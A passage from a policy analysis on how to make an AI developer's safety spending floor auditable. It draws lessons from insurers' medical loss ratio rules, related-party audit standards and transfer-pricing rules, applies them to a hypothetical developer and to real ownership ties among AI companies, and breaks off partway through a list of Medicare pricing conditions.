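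The regulation also lists 14 exclusions, among them marketing, fraud prevention and work designed mainly to control costs. Insurers cannot count activities paid for by grants. The last exclusion covers any activity that the regulation doesn't expressly allow, unless the government approves it. This puts the burden of proof on the insurer, and a spending floor for AI safety could use the same default for research that is hard to classify.

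For a time, regulators made the quality rule much easier to satisfy. From the 2017 reports onwards, insurers could claim 0.8% of premiums as quality spending without tracking it, even if they had spent less, according to CCIIO's *Medical Loss Ratios ~ Enforcement Examinations* (2019), a presentation by the federal office that enforces the ratio. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums could therefore claim $8 million without evidence. The current formula contains no such allowance.

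The enforcement office at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) checks every insurer's calculations each year and selects some insurers for a full examination, either at random or because of a complaint or a sign of risk. It had completed more than 50 examinations by January 2019. According to CMS's *MLR Examinations*, examiners test each element of an insurer's report and review the data behind it. They also request every agreement between the insurer and its affiliates that affects the figures.

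A recent example is CMS's *Report on the Medical Loss Ratio Examination* (2026) of Alliance Health and Life, a Michigan insurer. The company reported a ratio of 86.4% for large employers, which was above the minimum. The examiners recalculated it as 84.2%, and the company owed $944,406 in rebates.

The largest correction concerned prescription drugs. Alliance had paid a pharmacy benefit manager, a contractor that handles drug claims, more than the contractor paid the pharmacies, and had reported the whole amount as spending on care. The examiners removed the difference, which came to $4.9 million over three years for large employers. They also removed $1.7 million that Alliance had reported as quality improvement, including rent, depreciation, membership dues and payments to vendors. Some of these activities did not meet the definition of quality improvement, and Alliance could not document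 others.

Errors like these are common enough that an auditor should not treat them as a sign of fraud. CMS's *Health First Commercial Plans, Inc. Final MLR Examination Report* and *Tufts Associated HMO Final MLR Examination Report* describe mistakes that affected rebates, while its *Hometown Health Providers Insurance Company, Inc. Final MLR Examination Report* describes numerous mistakes that did not. Alliance was unlucky to be only 1.4 points above the minimum, and Developer D, which reported exactly its minimum, has no margin.

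### When the insurer owns the clinic

Alliance belongs to Henry Ford Health System, which also runs hospitals. None of the examiners' findings concerned the prices those hospitals charged, mainly because the regulation distinguishes between those who treat patients and those who do administrative work, regardless of who owns them.

The rule that caught Alliance's drug payments applies when a contractor pays somebody else to provide the care. The regulation, reprinted in J. J. Keller (2023), lets the insurer count only what the doctor or pharmacy received, not the contractor's profit and administrative costs. When the contractor's own employees treat the patient, federal guidance lets the insurer count the whole payment for treatment, including related administrative costs, according to *Alternative Provider Reimbursement Models*, an explanation by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. For example,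 the full price counts as care if a pharmacy benefit manager's own staff fill prescriptions by post, but only what the pharmacy receives counts if the manager pays a high-street pharmacy to fill them.

This makes sense when the clinic is independent. Every doctor's bill covers some rent and reception staff, and examiners could not realistically remove those costs from millions of bills. The insurer also has a reason to bargain over the price. But when the insurer and the clinic have the same parent company, a higher price moves money between two parts of one business and improves the insurer's ratio.

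Suppose an insurer has $1 billion of premiums after taxes and pays $830 million for care, $200 million of it to clinics that its parent owns. Its ratio is 83%, below the 85% floor, so it owes large employers a rebate of $20 million. If the clinics raise their prices by 10%, the insurer pays them another $20 million and its ratio rises to 85%. Patients receive the same care, the employers receive no rebate, and the parent keeps the $20 million.

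Richard Frank and Conrad Milhaupt examined this problem in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide government-funded cover, mostly to people over 65. The programme has its own 85% minimum. Their first paper, Brookings' *Profits, medical loss ratios, and the ownership structure of Medicare Advantage plans*, uses Kaiser Permanente as an illustration. In 2019, 71% of the Kaiser health plan's spending went to four companies with the same parent. Kaiser's hospitals made a gross profit of $3.73 billion that year, while the Medicare Advantage plans in one set of filings made a small loss, so the plans' results alone would not have shown the profit. Frank and Milhaupt did not accuse Kaiser of overcharging itself, and wrote that the extent of such practices was unknown.

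A follow-up Brookings paper, *Medicare Advantage spending, medical loss ratios, and related businesses*, looked for signs of the practice in data from 2016 to 2019. The data did not show the prices that affiliates charged, so the paper compared how much insurers spent per customer. It estimated that spending per customer was about $140, or 1.4%, higher when the affiliates' share of spending was 10 percentage points higher. That would raise a typical insurer's medical loss ratio by 1.3 points, enough to get some insurers over the minimum.

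The estimate is consistent with inflated prices but does not prove them. Insurers that own clinics may differ from other insurers in ways that the data do not capture, and the association was weaker after adjusting for customers' health. Insurers that relied more on affiliates also tended to have lower ratios, which would be surprising if they were all inflating their claims, but an insurer close to the minimum has the most to gain from inflating them. In a later Brookings article, *Related businesses and preservation of Medicare's Medical Loss Ratio rules*, Frank and Milhaupt recommended that insurers disclose the prices they pay affiliates and that the government set benchmarks for those prices.

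Researchers have since obtained some actual prices, because US insurers now have to publish what they pay. Arnold and Fulton (2025), in *UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers*, studied UnitedHealthcare, the country's largest private insurer, and Optum, a medical business also owned by UnitedHealth Group. UnitedHealthcare paid Optum's doctors 62% more than rival insurers paid them, according to Healthcare Dive. But it also paid other doctors 38% more than its rivals did. Arnold and Fulton therefore divided 1.62 by 1.38 to get 1.17, a premium for Optum of about 17% beyond what UnitedHealthcare's generally higher prices would explain. In areas where UnitedHealthcare had at least a quarter of the market, the premium was 61%.

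UnitedHealth called the study "flat-out wrong" and accused its funders of bias. The company said it paid Optum about the same as other doctors and could not offer competitive insurance if it paid 17% more. It also pointed out that the study covered only some services and that payments from UnitedHealthcare to Optum made up less than 0.2% of the sample. The limited sample is a reasonable criticism of how widely the result applies, but it does not explain why the premium was so much larger where UnitedHealthcare faced less competition.

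Other evidence supports the company. *UnitedHealthcare paid its own ASCs $1,625 less than other payers for procedures* (Becker's ASC Review) describes a study of 2023 prices at outpatient surgery centres. For a colonoscopy, UnitedHealthcare paid its own centres $1,690, while rival insurers paid them $3,315. At centres it did not own, it paid $2,618 and its rivals paid $3,502. Arnold and Fulton's calculation gives a discount of about 32% for the centres it owned. For arthroscopy, a type of joint surgery, the same calculation gives almost no difference.

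*Most Hospitals With Vertically Integrated MA Plans Charge Similar Prices* (Mackleby, 2026) reported that between 66% and 73% of hospitals with an affiliated Medicare Advantage insurer charged that insurer about the same as they charged unaffiliated insurers. On average, though, affiliated insurers paid 5.3% more for the same procedure at the same hospital.

These results are compatible because a parent company does not always want its affiliates to charge more. Low prices can help its insurer compete for customers, while high prices help most when the insurer would otherwise owe a rebate. Auditors deciding whether to examine an affiliate's prices should therefore first check how close the company is to its spending floor. Common ownership can also have benefits, such as better coordination between doctors and insurers, so a rule disallowing every payment to an affiliate would penalize some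 useful arrangements.

US regulators have been slow to close the gap. CMS proposed new audits of Medicare insurers' medical loss ratios and asked how it should deal with common ownership, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *CMS CY 2026 Parts C and D Proposals Focus on Informed Choice*. In response, *Comments on the Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes* (2025), from CAHPR at Brown University, said existing data could not show how much manipulation was happening and asked for records of ownership and of payments between related companies. The final rule left it unclear what would happen to the reporting proposals, according to AAMC's *CMS Releases CY26 MA, Part D Policy and Technical Changes Final Rule*. AIR's *Medicare Advantage Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Policy Options* (2026) still lists manipulation of the ratio as a risk and recommends changes to the ratio's rules.

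### New spending or old spending relabelled

An insurer that meets the 85% minimum may have spent that much on care before Congress required it. This isn't a problem if the aim is to guarantee a certain level of spending. But people who propose a floor for AI safety usually want developers to do more safety work than they would anyway, and an auditor needs a baseline level of spending to measure that increase.

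The US government has long had this problem with grants to schools. A school district that receives $1 million to help poor pupils could cut its own spending on them by the same amount and use the savings elsewhere. Congress has attached two conditions to such grants to prevent this. "Supplement, not supplant" requires the recipient to use the grant to add to its own spending, not to replace it. "Maintenance of effort" requires the recipient to keep its own spending at or near its level in an earlier year.

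Maintenance of effort is the easier condition to check, because an auditor only has to compare two years of accounts. To test whether a grant has replaced other money, the auditor must judge what the recipient would have done without the grant. A useful clue is whether the recipient paid for the same activity from its own funds the year before.

Suppose Developer D reported $1.6 billion of safety spending in the year before its floor took effect and $2.0 billion in the year after. The $400 million increase may come from reclassifying a team that tested products for customers, which D counted as product development in the first year and as safety in the second. The auditor can detect this by recalculating the first year's spending with the second year's definitions. If reclassification explains the whole increase, both years come to $2.0 billion, and the floor has produced no additional work.

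That calculation is possible only if the company keeps its old records in enough detail to sort them again. Ava Community Energy, a public electricity supplier in California that follows PG&E's rates, makes a similar request in *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026), which recommends that utilities use the same cost categories from one rate case to the next. It also criticizes the commission's approval of a substantial amount of spending in separate proceedings, which makes the total hard to see.

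A developer can also use an affiliate to make its safety spending appear to rise. If D employs 500 safety researchers at a cost of $450 million, it can transfer them to its affiliate S and buy back their work for $500 million. D's safety spending then rises by $50 million, although the same people are doing the same research. D could also take over researchers whom S had employed at its own expense. D's spending would rise by their full cost, but the group's would not change. An auditor can avoid counting either change as a real increase by measuring the baseline for the whole group.

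Maintenance of effort has drawbacks for a company growing as fast as an AI developer. If D's research budget doubled to $20 billion, D could satisfy the condition by keeping its safety spending at $2.0 billion, which would halve the share that goes to safety. A baseline in dollars also discourages a company from finding cheaper ways to do the same work, and gives it a reason to spend little in the year that will become the baseline. A percentage floor rises with the budget, so the two rules work better together than either does alone.

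### Spending and results

The main objection to all such floors is that they reward spending, and a company can spend more while becoming less safe. For example, California's Public Advocates Office, which represents customers, complained that PG&E had failed for five years in a row to complete a programme to replace worn power lines before they broke. PG&E underspent on that programme by $101 million between 2020 and 2024. In 2024 alone, it overspent by about $220 million on emergency replacements, including lines that had already failed. An independent safety monitor found that PG&E was replacing only about half the miles it needed to each year. If a floor counted both programmes as safety, the emergency spending would have helped PG&E meet it.

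A developer could benefit in the same way. If D released a dangerous model and spent $300 million containing the damage, that work would be about safety. But counting it toward the floor would let D cut $300 million from the research that might have prevented the problem.

The medical loss ratio has a related flaw. An insurer that must spend 85% of premiums on care can keep up to 15% for administration and profit, which is $150 of a $1,000 premium and $180 of a $1,200 premium. It can therefore gain from higher medical costs if it can pass them on to customers. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the rule, which was meant to protect consumers, now encourages corporate behaviour that drives costs up.

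Measuring results instead of spending would not solve the problem, because companies can manipulate those measures too. Until 2007, PG&E managers received bonuses if their crews reported fewer gas leaks, according to the Consumer Federation of California. After the bonuses ended, the company had to inspect its whole distribution system again, and the number of serious leaks that crews reported each year rose nearly tenfold. A regulator who relied on the earlier figures would have thought the system much safer than it was and rewarded PG&E for not finding leaks.

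The worst accidents are also too rare to measure a company by. PG&E could have neglected a pipeline for years without an explosion, so the commission could have learned very little from the absence of one. Regulators can at least get spending figures every year, before an accident happens. These figures are most useful when the company must also report how much work it completed and someone else can inspect that work. An AI developer might report how many models it tested before release or how many known flaws it fixed. It could inflate those counts with easy tests and trivial flaws, so an inspector would need to look at a sample. A spending floor without such checks gives reasonable protection against a developer that neglects safety, but little against one determined to spend the money badly.

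### What a testable AI safety floor would specify

The numerator should include only spending on a closed list of activities, plus any others the regulator approves. The developer would have to document that each charge meets the definition, as insurers do for quality improvement. The rule also has to specify whether shared costs count. Examiners removed rent and depreciation from Alliance's quality spending. If an auditor likewise removed all $300 million of D's overhead, D's numerator would fall to $1.7 billion, or 17% of its research and development total.

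The denominator needs equal care, because a company can also meet a percentage floor by shrinking its total research spending. D's floor is 20% of $10 billion, or $2 billion. If D moved $1 billion of capability research to S, and S paid for it from its own funds, D's total would fall to $9 billion and its floor to $1.8 billion. The group would still be doing as much research as before. Measuring research spending across the whole group would prevent this.

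The period over which spending is averaged should be long enough to smooth out large projects but short enough that the developer cannot put everything off. OpenAI left the choice of period open in its 20% pledge. Under a three-year average like the insurers', and with a constant research budget, D could meet a 20% floor by spending 10% in the first year, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. If powerful models arrived in the first year, much of that spending would come too late. Adding an annual minimum of 15% would leave some flexibility and prevent the worst delays.

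The rule should also say which year spending counts toward. For each year, insurers count claims for care given that year, including those paid by March 31 of the next. A similar requirement would stop D from counting an advance to an affiliate for work the affiliate had not yet done.

Whenever the developer changes its definitions, it should have to recalculate the previous year's spending, which serves as the baseline, and publish both the original and recalculated figures. These figures should cover the whole corporate group, so that moving a team from one company in the group to another does not look like new work.

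Finally, the rule has to cover affiliates explicitly. If S charged D $500 million and paid an outside laboratory $420 million to do the research, the insurance rule for contractors would count only the $420 million, and D would miss its floor by $80 million. But if S's own employees did the research, the same rule would count the full $500 million, even if S had doubled its price. An AI floor should not copy that exception. It could count an affiliate's work at the affiliate's cost or an arm's-length price, whichever is lower. An auditor must first establish which of D's suppliers are affiliates, and D's own list may be incomplete.

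## How auditors find related companies

Developer D tells its auditor that two of its suppliers, C and S, are affiliates. The auditor must still look for others, because a developer that wanted to hide a dealing with an affiliate would not disclose that affiliate, and an honest developer might not know who owns every supplier. Financial auditors have faced this problem for decades. They rely on accounting rules that define a related party and on audit standards that explain how to look for related parties the company has not mentioned.

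### Who counts as related

American companies follow ASC 850, a chapter of the US accounting rules, and companies in many other countries follow the international standard IAS 24. Both define related parties mainly by control, influence and management.

Control is the power to direct a company's management and policies. It usually comes from holding most of the votes, but it can also come from a contract or the right to appoint the board. Two companies are under common control when the same person or company controls both, as D's owner controls C and S. Significant influence is the power to take part in a company's decisions without controlling them. Accountants presume that an investor with 20% of the votes has significant influence unless the evidence shows otherwise. A smaller investor can have it too, for instance through a seat on the board.

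Directors and senior managers are related parties because they can steer the company's business towards themselves. ASC 850 and IAS 24 both include their close families. ASC 850 also includes anyone who owns more than 10% of the votes, while IAS 24 sets no such threshold.

IAS 24 and ASC 850 differ most on suppliers. Under IAS 24, a supplier is not a related party merely because a company depends on it, and two companies are not related merely because they share a director. But ASC 850 has a catch-all that covers any party with enough influence over another that one of them might not fully pursue its own interests.

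The legal definition of an affiliate is usually narrower than the accounting definition of a related party. US securities regulations define affiliates by control alone, in almost the same words as ASC 850's own definition of affiliates, so every affiliate under those regulations is also a related party. Other laws set specific voting thresholds. US banking law treats 25% of a class of voting shares as control, and the law on investment funds calls anyone with 5% of the votes an affiliated person.

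Suppose D's $300 million of overhead includes $40 million for computer support from F, a company owned by the sister of D's owner. F is probably a related party, because either sibling could influence the other in dealings between the two companies. But D's owner does not control F, so it is not an affiliate. A safety rule that restricted only payments to affiliates would not cover F, even if D paid it twice the market price. Rule writers could avoid this gap by using the accounting definition of a related party.

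### The search for undisclosed relationships

Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 2410*. It comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator that writes their standards and inspects their work.

The auditor begins by asking managers to name the company's related parties, and to say what has changed since the previous year and what the company bought from or sold to each of them. Managers also have to explain why they dealt with a related party instead of an unrelated one, and whether any deal bypassed the usual approval. The auditor then puts similar questions to other people likely to know, such as in-house lawyers, internal auditors and the staff who process the payments. Finally, the auditor asks the audit committee, the directors who oversee the company's accounts. At D, the head of safety research and the finance director might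 give different reasons for choosing S, and the auditor would want to know why.

Next, the auditor uses the answers to judge where the accounts are most likely to be wrong and plans more work there. An auditor of D's safety budget would start with the bills from C and S, which make up 85% of that budget.

The auditor also has to test whether the list of related parties is complete. Checking how the company compiled it is not enough. The auditor must read the minutes of shareholders' and directors' meetings, and watch for signs of an undisclosed relationship throughout the rest of the audit. AS 2410 gives examples of such signs, and the right-hand column below applies some of them to D:

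| Sign | How it might appear in D's safety budget |
|---|---|
| Prices far from the market price | A laboratory charges D twice the usual rate for testing a model |
| Loans with no interest or no fixed repayment date | D advances money to a laboratory, with no date for repaying it or doing the work |
| Premises or services provided free | D's safety team occupies an office and pays no rent |
| A deal made just before the year ends and undone soon after | D books $50 million of research in December and gets the money back in January |
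| A middleman who keeps a margin but serves no apparent purpose | D rents chips from a broker, which rents them from C for less |
| Two companies that pay each other similar amounts | D pays a company for research, and the company pays D the same sum for software |

Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A young laboratory may need money in advance, and a broker may find chips that D could not have found on its own. Auditors use the signs to decide which suppliers' owners to look up.

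The auditor can identify owners from shareholder registers, organization charts, tax filings and managers' conflict-of-interest declarations. The standard also suggests less obvious records, such as invoices from the company's lawyers, life insurance policies, executives' expense claims and whistleblower reports, any of which may mention a business that nobody disclosed. Contracts renegotiated during the year are also worth reading, since the new terms may favour a related party.

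If D's auditor noticed that F's invoices carried the home address of the owner's sister, the auditor would need evidence beyond the answers of D's managers to establish the relationship. The auditor would then have to find out why D had left F off its list, and tell the rest of the audit team F's name because it might turn up in their work too. The auditor would also look for other omissions and reconsider how far to trust D's controls. If the omission suggested fraud or another illegal act, the auditor would have further legal duties.

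For each important transaction with a related party, the auditor reads the contract and compares its terms with the purpose managers gave for the deal. The auditor also checks who approved the deal and whether the related party can pay what it owes. Reading the contract can change how a deal appears in the accounts. Roytburg reported in Fortune (2026) that a subsidiary of xAI had sold AI chips to Valor, the investment firm of a SpaceX director, and leased them back. PwC's auditors concluded that the subsidiary had kept effective control of the chips, which made Valor a lender. SpaceX's balance sheet therefore includes $9 billion of debt to a related party.

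The purpose of a contract is particularly useful evidence in a safety audit. If D's managers say they hired S for its unusual expertise in testing models, the auditor can check whether S employed anyone with that expertise when D signed the contract.

If a company states in its accounts that it dealt with a related party on arm's-length terms, the auditor must find evidence for the claim. If there isn't enough and the company won't change the wording, the auditor has to qualify the audit opinion or issue an adverse one. This duty applies even if the company adds "management believes that" to the claim, but not if it makes no such claim.

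Finally, the auditor tells the audit committee about any related parties the company had not disclosed, and any significant deals that lacked approval or an apparent business purpose. Reporting works best if the committee is independent of whoever gains from the deals. In a private company like D, the controlling owner may have chosen every committee member.

Auditors in many other countries follow the international standard ISA 550, and DeepMind's auditor works under the British version. The procedures are similar to those in the US standards, but ISA 550 includes a minimum definition of a related party for places where the accounting rules define the term weakly or not at all. It also requires the auditor to treat every significant related-party transaction outside the normal course of business as a significant risk, which the US standards leave more to the auditor's judgment.

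### How well auditors apply the standards

*Deficiencies in Auditing Related-Party Transactions* examined 43 cases in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took action against auditors over their work on related parties. It concluded that the auditors failed mainly because they lacked professional scepticism and care. Better standards would probably not have prevented the failures. The study recommended smaller changes, such as having audit teams discuss related-party abuse in their meetings about how fraud might occur.

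The study predates AS 2410, which the PCAOB adopted in 2014, so it did not test the current standard. It also covered only discovered frauds. If an auditor missed a fraud because they had carefully followed weak standards, the SEC would have had little reason to take action, and the case would not be in the sample. The finding is still a warning to anyone designing safety audits that a longer list of procedures will achieve little if the auditor accepts the developer's explanations too readily.

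More recent evidence comes from inspections of the auditors of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. Many broker-dealers belong to larger groups and share staff, offices and revenue with their parents under written agreements, so their accounts raise some of the same questions as D's. PCAOB's *Broker-Dealer Audit Focus* (2026), a staff publication, reports that inspectors keep finding problems with the way auditors test these dealings. It describes five common ones:

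- The auditor did not test how the group had divided revenues and expenses, or whether the data behind the division were accurate and complete.
- The auditor did not check that the amounts matched the written agreement.
- The auditor did not assess whether a parent or affiliate could pay a large debt to the broker-dealer.
- The auditor missed omissions or errors in what the accounts disclosed about these dealings.
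- The auditor did not report its evaluation to the audit committee.

The first two would be serious in an audit of D. If S's contract allows it to bill for researchers' time but not their travel, an auditor who never reads the contract will not notice that D has charged the travel to safety. The PCAOB's staff suggest comparing the amounts with the affiliate's own records and asking why any change was made to the sharing agreement.

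Inspectors found faults in 66% of the broker-dealer audits they examined in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). They examined 103 audits, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Publishes Annual Report on Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026). Most of the faults were in areas other than related-party work, especially revenue. Keiter's *Broker-Dealer Audit Inspections* puts deficiencies in related-party work at 36% for the previous year's inspections.

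These rates may overstate the problem at a large AI developer. The PCAOB wrote its advice mainly for auditors of smaller broker-dealers, while big AI companies tend to hire the largest accounting firms. A fault in an audit also does not mean the accounts were wrong. But the inspections show that auditors often neglect dealings between companies in the same group even when a standard specifically covers them, and no standard yet covers safety budgets.

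### Ties among AI companies

The largest AI developers share many owners, suppliers and investors. These ties are public and ordinary, and none is a sign of misconduct. The table classifies some of these ties using the accounting tests.

| Tie | Basis | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI | The foundation appoints the board | Control |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Large minority stake, supplies computing | Influence |
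| Alphabet and Google DeepMind | Full ownership | Control |
| SpaceX and xAI | Full ownership; earlier, the same controlling owner | Control |
| SpaceX and Tesla | Elon Musk runs both and owns part of Tesla | At least influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Non-voting stake, supplies computing | Commercial, with possible influence |
| Google and Anthropic | Non-voting stake, supplies computing | Commercial, with possible influence |
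| SpaceX and Anthropic | Supplies computing | Commercial only |

An auditor cannot rely on the size of a stake to tell who controls a company. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and Microsoft owns 27%, but that only the foundation appoints the board. The foundation therefore controls OpenAI despite having the smaller stake. At the end of 2025, $26.8 billion of the foundation's holdings were rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

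If OpenAI had to spend a minimum amount on safety and gave safety money to the OpenAI Foundation, the money would go to an affiliate, even though the foundation is a charity. A payment to Microsoft for computing would go to a related party. Microsoft has accounted for its stake in OpenAI by the equity method, which accountants use when an investor has significant influence over a company.

Google DeepMind's affiliates are easier to identify, because Alphabet controls it and every other company in the group is an affiliate. An auditor could get a list of these companies from Alphabet. Alphabet's consolidated accounts are less helpful, because ASC 850 does not require a group to disclose transactions between its companies that are eliminated in consolidation.

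Musk's companies are related in more than one way. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its initial public offering, reported that he held 85.1% of the company's votes. SpaceX treated its February 2026 purchase of xAI as a merger of companies under common control. The two were therefore affiliates before the merger, and xAI has been a SpaceX subsidiary since.

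Musk is also Tesla's chief executive and owned about 20% of it in November 2025. Tesla owned less than 1% of SpaceX's Class A shares. Tesla is a related party of SpaceX because Musk controls SpaceX and can significantly influence Tesla. It is an affiliate only if his stake and his role as chief executive amount to control of Tesla, which is a matter of judgment. The filing includes Tesla in a section on Musk's "affiliated entities", but that heading does not establish that he controls it.

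xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, up from $191 million in 2024, and another $303 million in the first four months of 2026. Investors know this because the SEC requires companies to describe deals above $120,000 in which certain people have a material interest. The rule covers directors, executives, owners of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and their close families. Antonio Gracias, Valor's founder, qualifies both as a SpaceX director and because he held 7.3% of the Class A shares, though he had less than 1% of the total votes.

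The $120,000 threshold is low enough that the filing includes a lease on which xAI paid $2 million in 2025 to a company Musk owns. If a developer has listed shares, a good first check is to compare the list of related companies it gives an auditor with this section of its filings. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) described a proposal to adjust the threshold, which has stood for almost two decades, so the section may become shorter. Private developers do not have to publish this section.

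Anthropic's largest investors are also its suppliers. After Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. All of those shares are non-voting. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* adds that Amazon has no board seat and no right to send an observer.

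Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion on computing from Google by 2033 and $110 billion from Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Google, Amazon and Microsoft handled 48% of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026. In its filing, Anthropic describes the cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

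Amazon does not control Anthropic and has no votes, so it meets neither the 10% test in ASC 850 nor the 20% threshold for presuming significant influence. An accountant could still find significant influence, because large transactions between an investor and a company are one of the factors. However, IAS 24 does not count a supplier as a related party if its only power comes from the customer's dependence on it. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that relying on a few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest".

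Control matters more than influence for a safety budget because whoever controls a developer decides which prices it accepts. If Anthropic paid Amazon $100 more than some computing was worth, Amazon would gain $100 as the supplier and lose about $15 as a shareholder. But Amazon has no vote on whether Anthropic accepts the price. Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust elects most of the board, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. The founders would lose money on the overpayment along with the other shareholders. D's owner, by contrast, controls both sides of every deal with C.

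Critics have complained that money in the industry moves in circles, because companies invest in Anthropic, which then pays them for computing. Amazon's case only loosely matches the last sign in the earlier table, in which two companies pay each other similar amounts. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, while Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon. An auditor would mainly need to confirm that Anthropic received the computing it paid for.

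A contract of any size does not by itself make two companies related. Anthropic rents machines from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029, according to an earlier version of SpaceX's filing. That is up to $15 billion a year, far more than xAI buys from Tesla. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

### Materiality and the limits of a financial audit

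An auditor may find every related party and still have no reason to object to a safety budget. Financial auditors check whether the accounts are free of material errors, meaning errors large enough to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts. They often start with a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit, or around 1% of revenue or costs if the company makes little profit.

Suppose D's total costs are $16 billion and its auditor sets the threshold at 1%, or $160 million. D pays S $100 million in December for research that S will do the following year, and wrongly records it as this year's expense. The error is below the threshold, so the auditor could approve the accounts without a correction. But the $100 million is 5% of the safety budget, and without it D has spent only $1.9 billion and missed its floor.

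Auditors can also miss larger sums, because misallocating them may not make the accounts wrong. If S did $500 million of capability research and D called it safety research, D's accounts would still be right, because both kinds of work go on the same research and development line. The accounts would also be right if S charged an inflated price, because D did pay it. Accounting rules require D to disclose the relationship and the amount, but not to show that the price was fair.

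In 1999 guidance, however, SEC staff warned auditors not to rely on a percentage alone, and gave the example of a small misstatement that affects whether a company complies with regulations. This would make the $100 million error harder to dismiss, but it would not help with the relabelled research, which involves no misstatement. Penalties for missing a floor set by law could also bring the question into the audit. If missing the floor would cost D $400 million, the auditor would have to consider whether D had missed it. A voluntary pledge usually carries no such penalty.

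A separate audit of the safety budget could set its own threshold. At 1% of $2.0 billion, the threshold would be $20 million, so the auditor would have to examine F's $40 million bill, which is only a quarter of the threshold for D's accounts as a whole. Even a $20 million threshold could miss a breach, because D has no margin above its floor.

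## Testing the prices affiliates charge each other

Developer D paid its affiliate C $4.00 for each accelerator-hour that D charged to its safety budget. Each hour cost C $2.00 to supply, and unrelated companies charge $2.50 for the same thing. So $2.00 of every $4.00 covers C's costs, $0.50 is the profit an ordinary supplier would make, and the other $1.50 is excess profit that D has reported as safety spending. Over 300 million hours, the excess comes to $450 million.

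D's owner keeps the excess through C and also avoids paying for more safety work. At $2.50 an hour, D would have needed another 180 million hours to report the same $1.2 billion, and those hours would have cost C $360 million to supply. An auditor who has only D's invoices cannot see this and needs another figure to compare with the $4.00.

### Market, cost and profit tests

Tax authorities have long dealt with this problem, because multinational groups can use transfer prices to shift profit into low-tax countries. They test these prices with several methods, which differ mainly in what the auditor compares.

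The most direct method is to find comparable sales, ideally from the two affiliates' own dealings with outsiders. If C rents identical chips to an unrelated laboratory for $2.50 an hour, C's managers will find it hard to explain why D pays $4.00. If neither affiliate deals with outsiders, the auditor can look for a sale between two unrelated companies and adjust for differences in the product or the contract.

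When nobody else sells the same thing, the auditor can start with the affiliate's cost and add the margin that independent suppliers earn on similar work. With a 10% margin, C's price would be $2.20 an hour, and D could claim $660 million. This method suits contract research, which has no list price, but it rewards high costs. If C were badly run and spent $3.00 an hour, it could charge $3.30.

The auditor can also compare the affiliate's profit rate with that of similar independent companies. C's profit is half of what D pays it. If independent data centre companies keep 20% of their revenue as profit, C would have to cut its price to $2.50 to match them. This test needs only published accounts for the independent companies, but it can miss an inflated price if C has other customers. Suppose C makes $600 million on D's $1.2 billion and loses $200 million on $800 million of outside business.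 Its total profit is $400 million on revenue of $2.0 billion, or 20%. The auditor would find nothing unusual unless C produced separate figures for its contract with D.

### Three American pricing rules

Some US regulators set the pricing rule in advance instead of leaving auditors to choose a method. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) does this for electric utilities with captive customers, who pay rates based on the utility's costs. Such a utility could enrich an affiliate by overpaying or undercharging it, and customers would bear the cost either way.

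FERC's rule therefore treats a utility's sales to affiliates differently from its purchases. eCFR's *Cross-Subsidization Restrictions on Affiliate Transactions* (2008) says that a utility selling goods or services other than electricity to an affiliate must charge its own cost or the market price, whichever is higher. When it buys them from an affiliate, it may not pay more than the market price. Under a similar rule for safety budgets, D could claim $2.50 for each of C's hours. If D's safety team spent $40 million developing testing software, D could not sell it to its other affiliate, S, for $10 million and would have to charge at least $40 million.

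The cap on purchases lets an efficient affiliate keep an ordinary profit. FERC is stricter with a centralized service company, which provides shared services to the group. As FERC (2020) summarizes the rule, a utility may pay such a company no more than cost. Groups that operate in a single state may also exchange general administrative and management services at cost. Some fuel whose price is regulated separately is exempt, and the commission can permit other exceptions.

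Government contracts raise a different problem, because the US government often pays a contractor's costs plus a fee. If a $100 part passed through three affiliates and each added 10%, the government would pay $133 before the contractor's own fee. *Material costs*, a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, therefore values transfers between companies under common control at the cost incurred.

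A contractor can claim the affiliate's normal price instead if the affiliate has an established practice of charging other parts of the group a price other than cost for commercial work. The item must also qualify for an exception, such as the one for commercial products, and the government's contracting officer must not have found the price unreasonable. Mondaq's *Risky Business Intracompany Transfers at Price v Cost* explains that these exceptions cover purchases for which the contractor does not have to give the government its cost or pricing data. If the affiliate uses a catalogue or market price, the contractor should adjust it for the quantity. This would matter for D, since a customer who buys 300 million hours should not pay the single-hour rate.

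Medicare's rule for hospitals and nursing homes combines a cost test with a market test. According to FindLaw's text of the regulation, a provider that buys from a company its owner controls is in effect buying from itself. It can claim only the related company's cost for the supply, up to the market price. The market-price cap prevents the provider from passing on the costs of an inefficient affiliate. Medicare's rules for insurers set no such limit on the prices charged by clinics that an insurer's parent owns.

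A Medicare provider can claim the related company's full charge if it presents convincing evidence on four points:

- The supplier is a genuinely separate organization.
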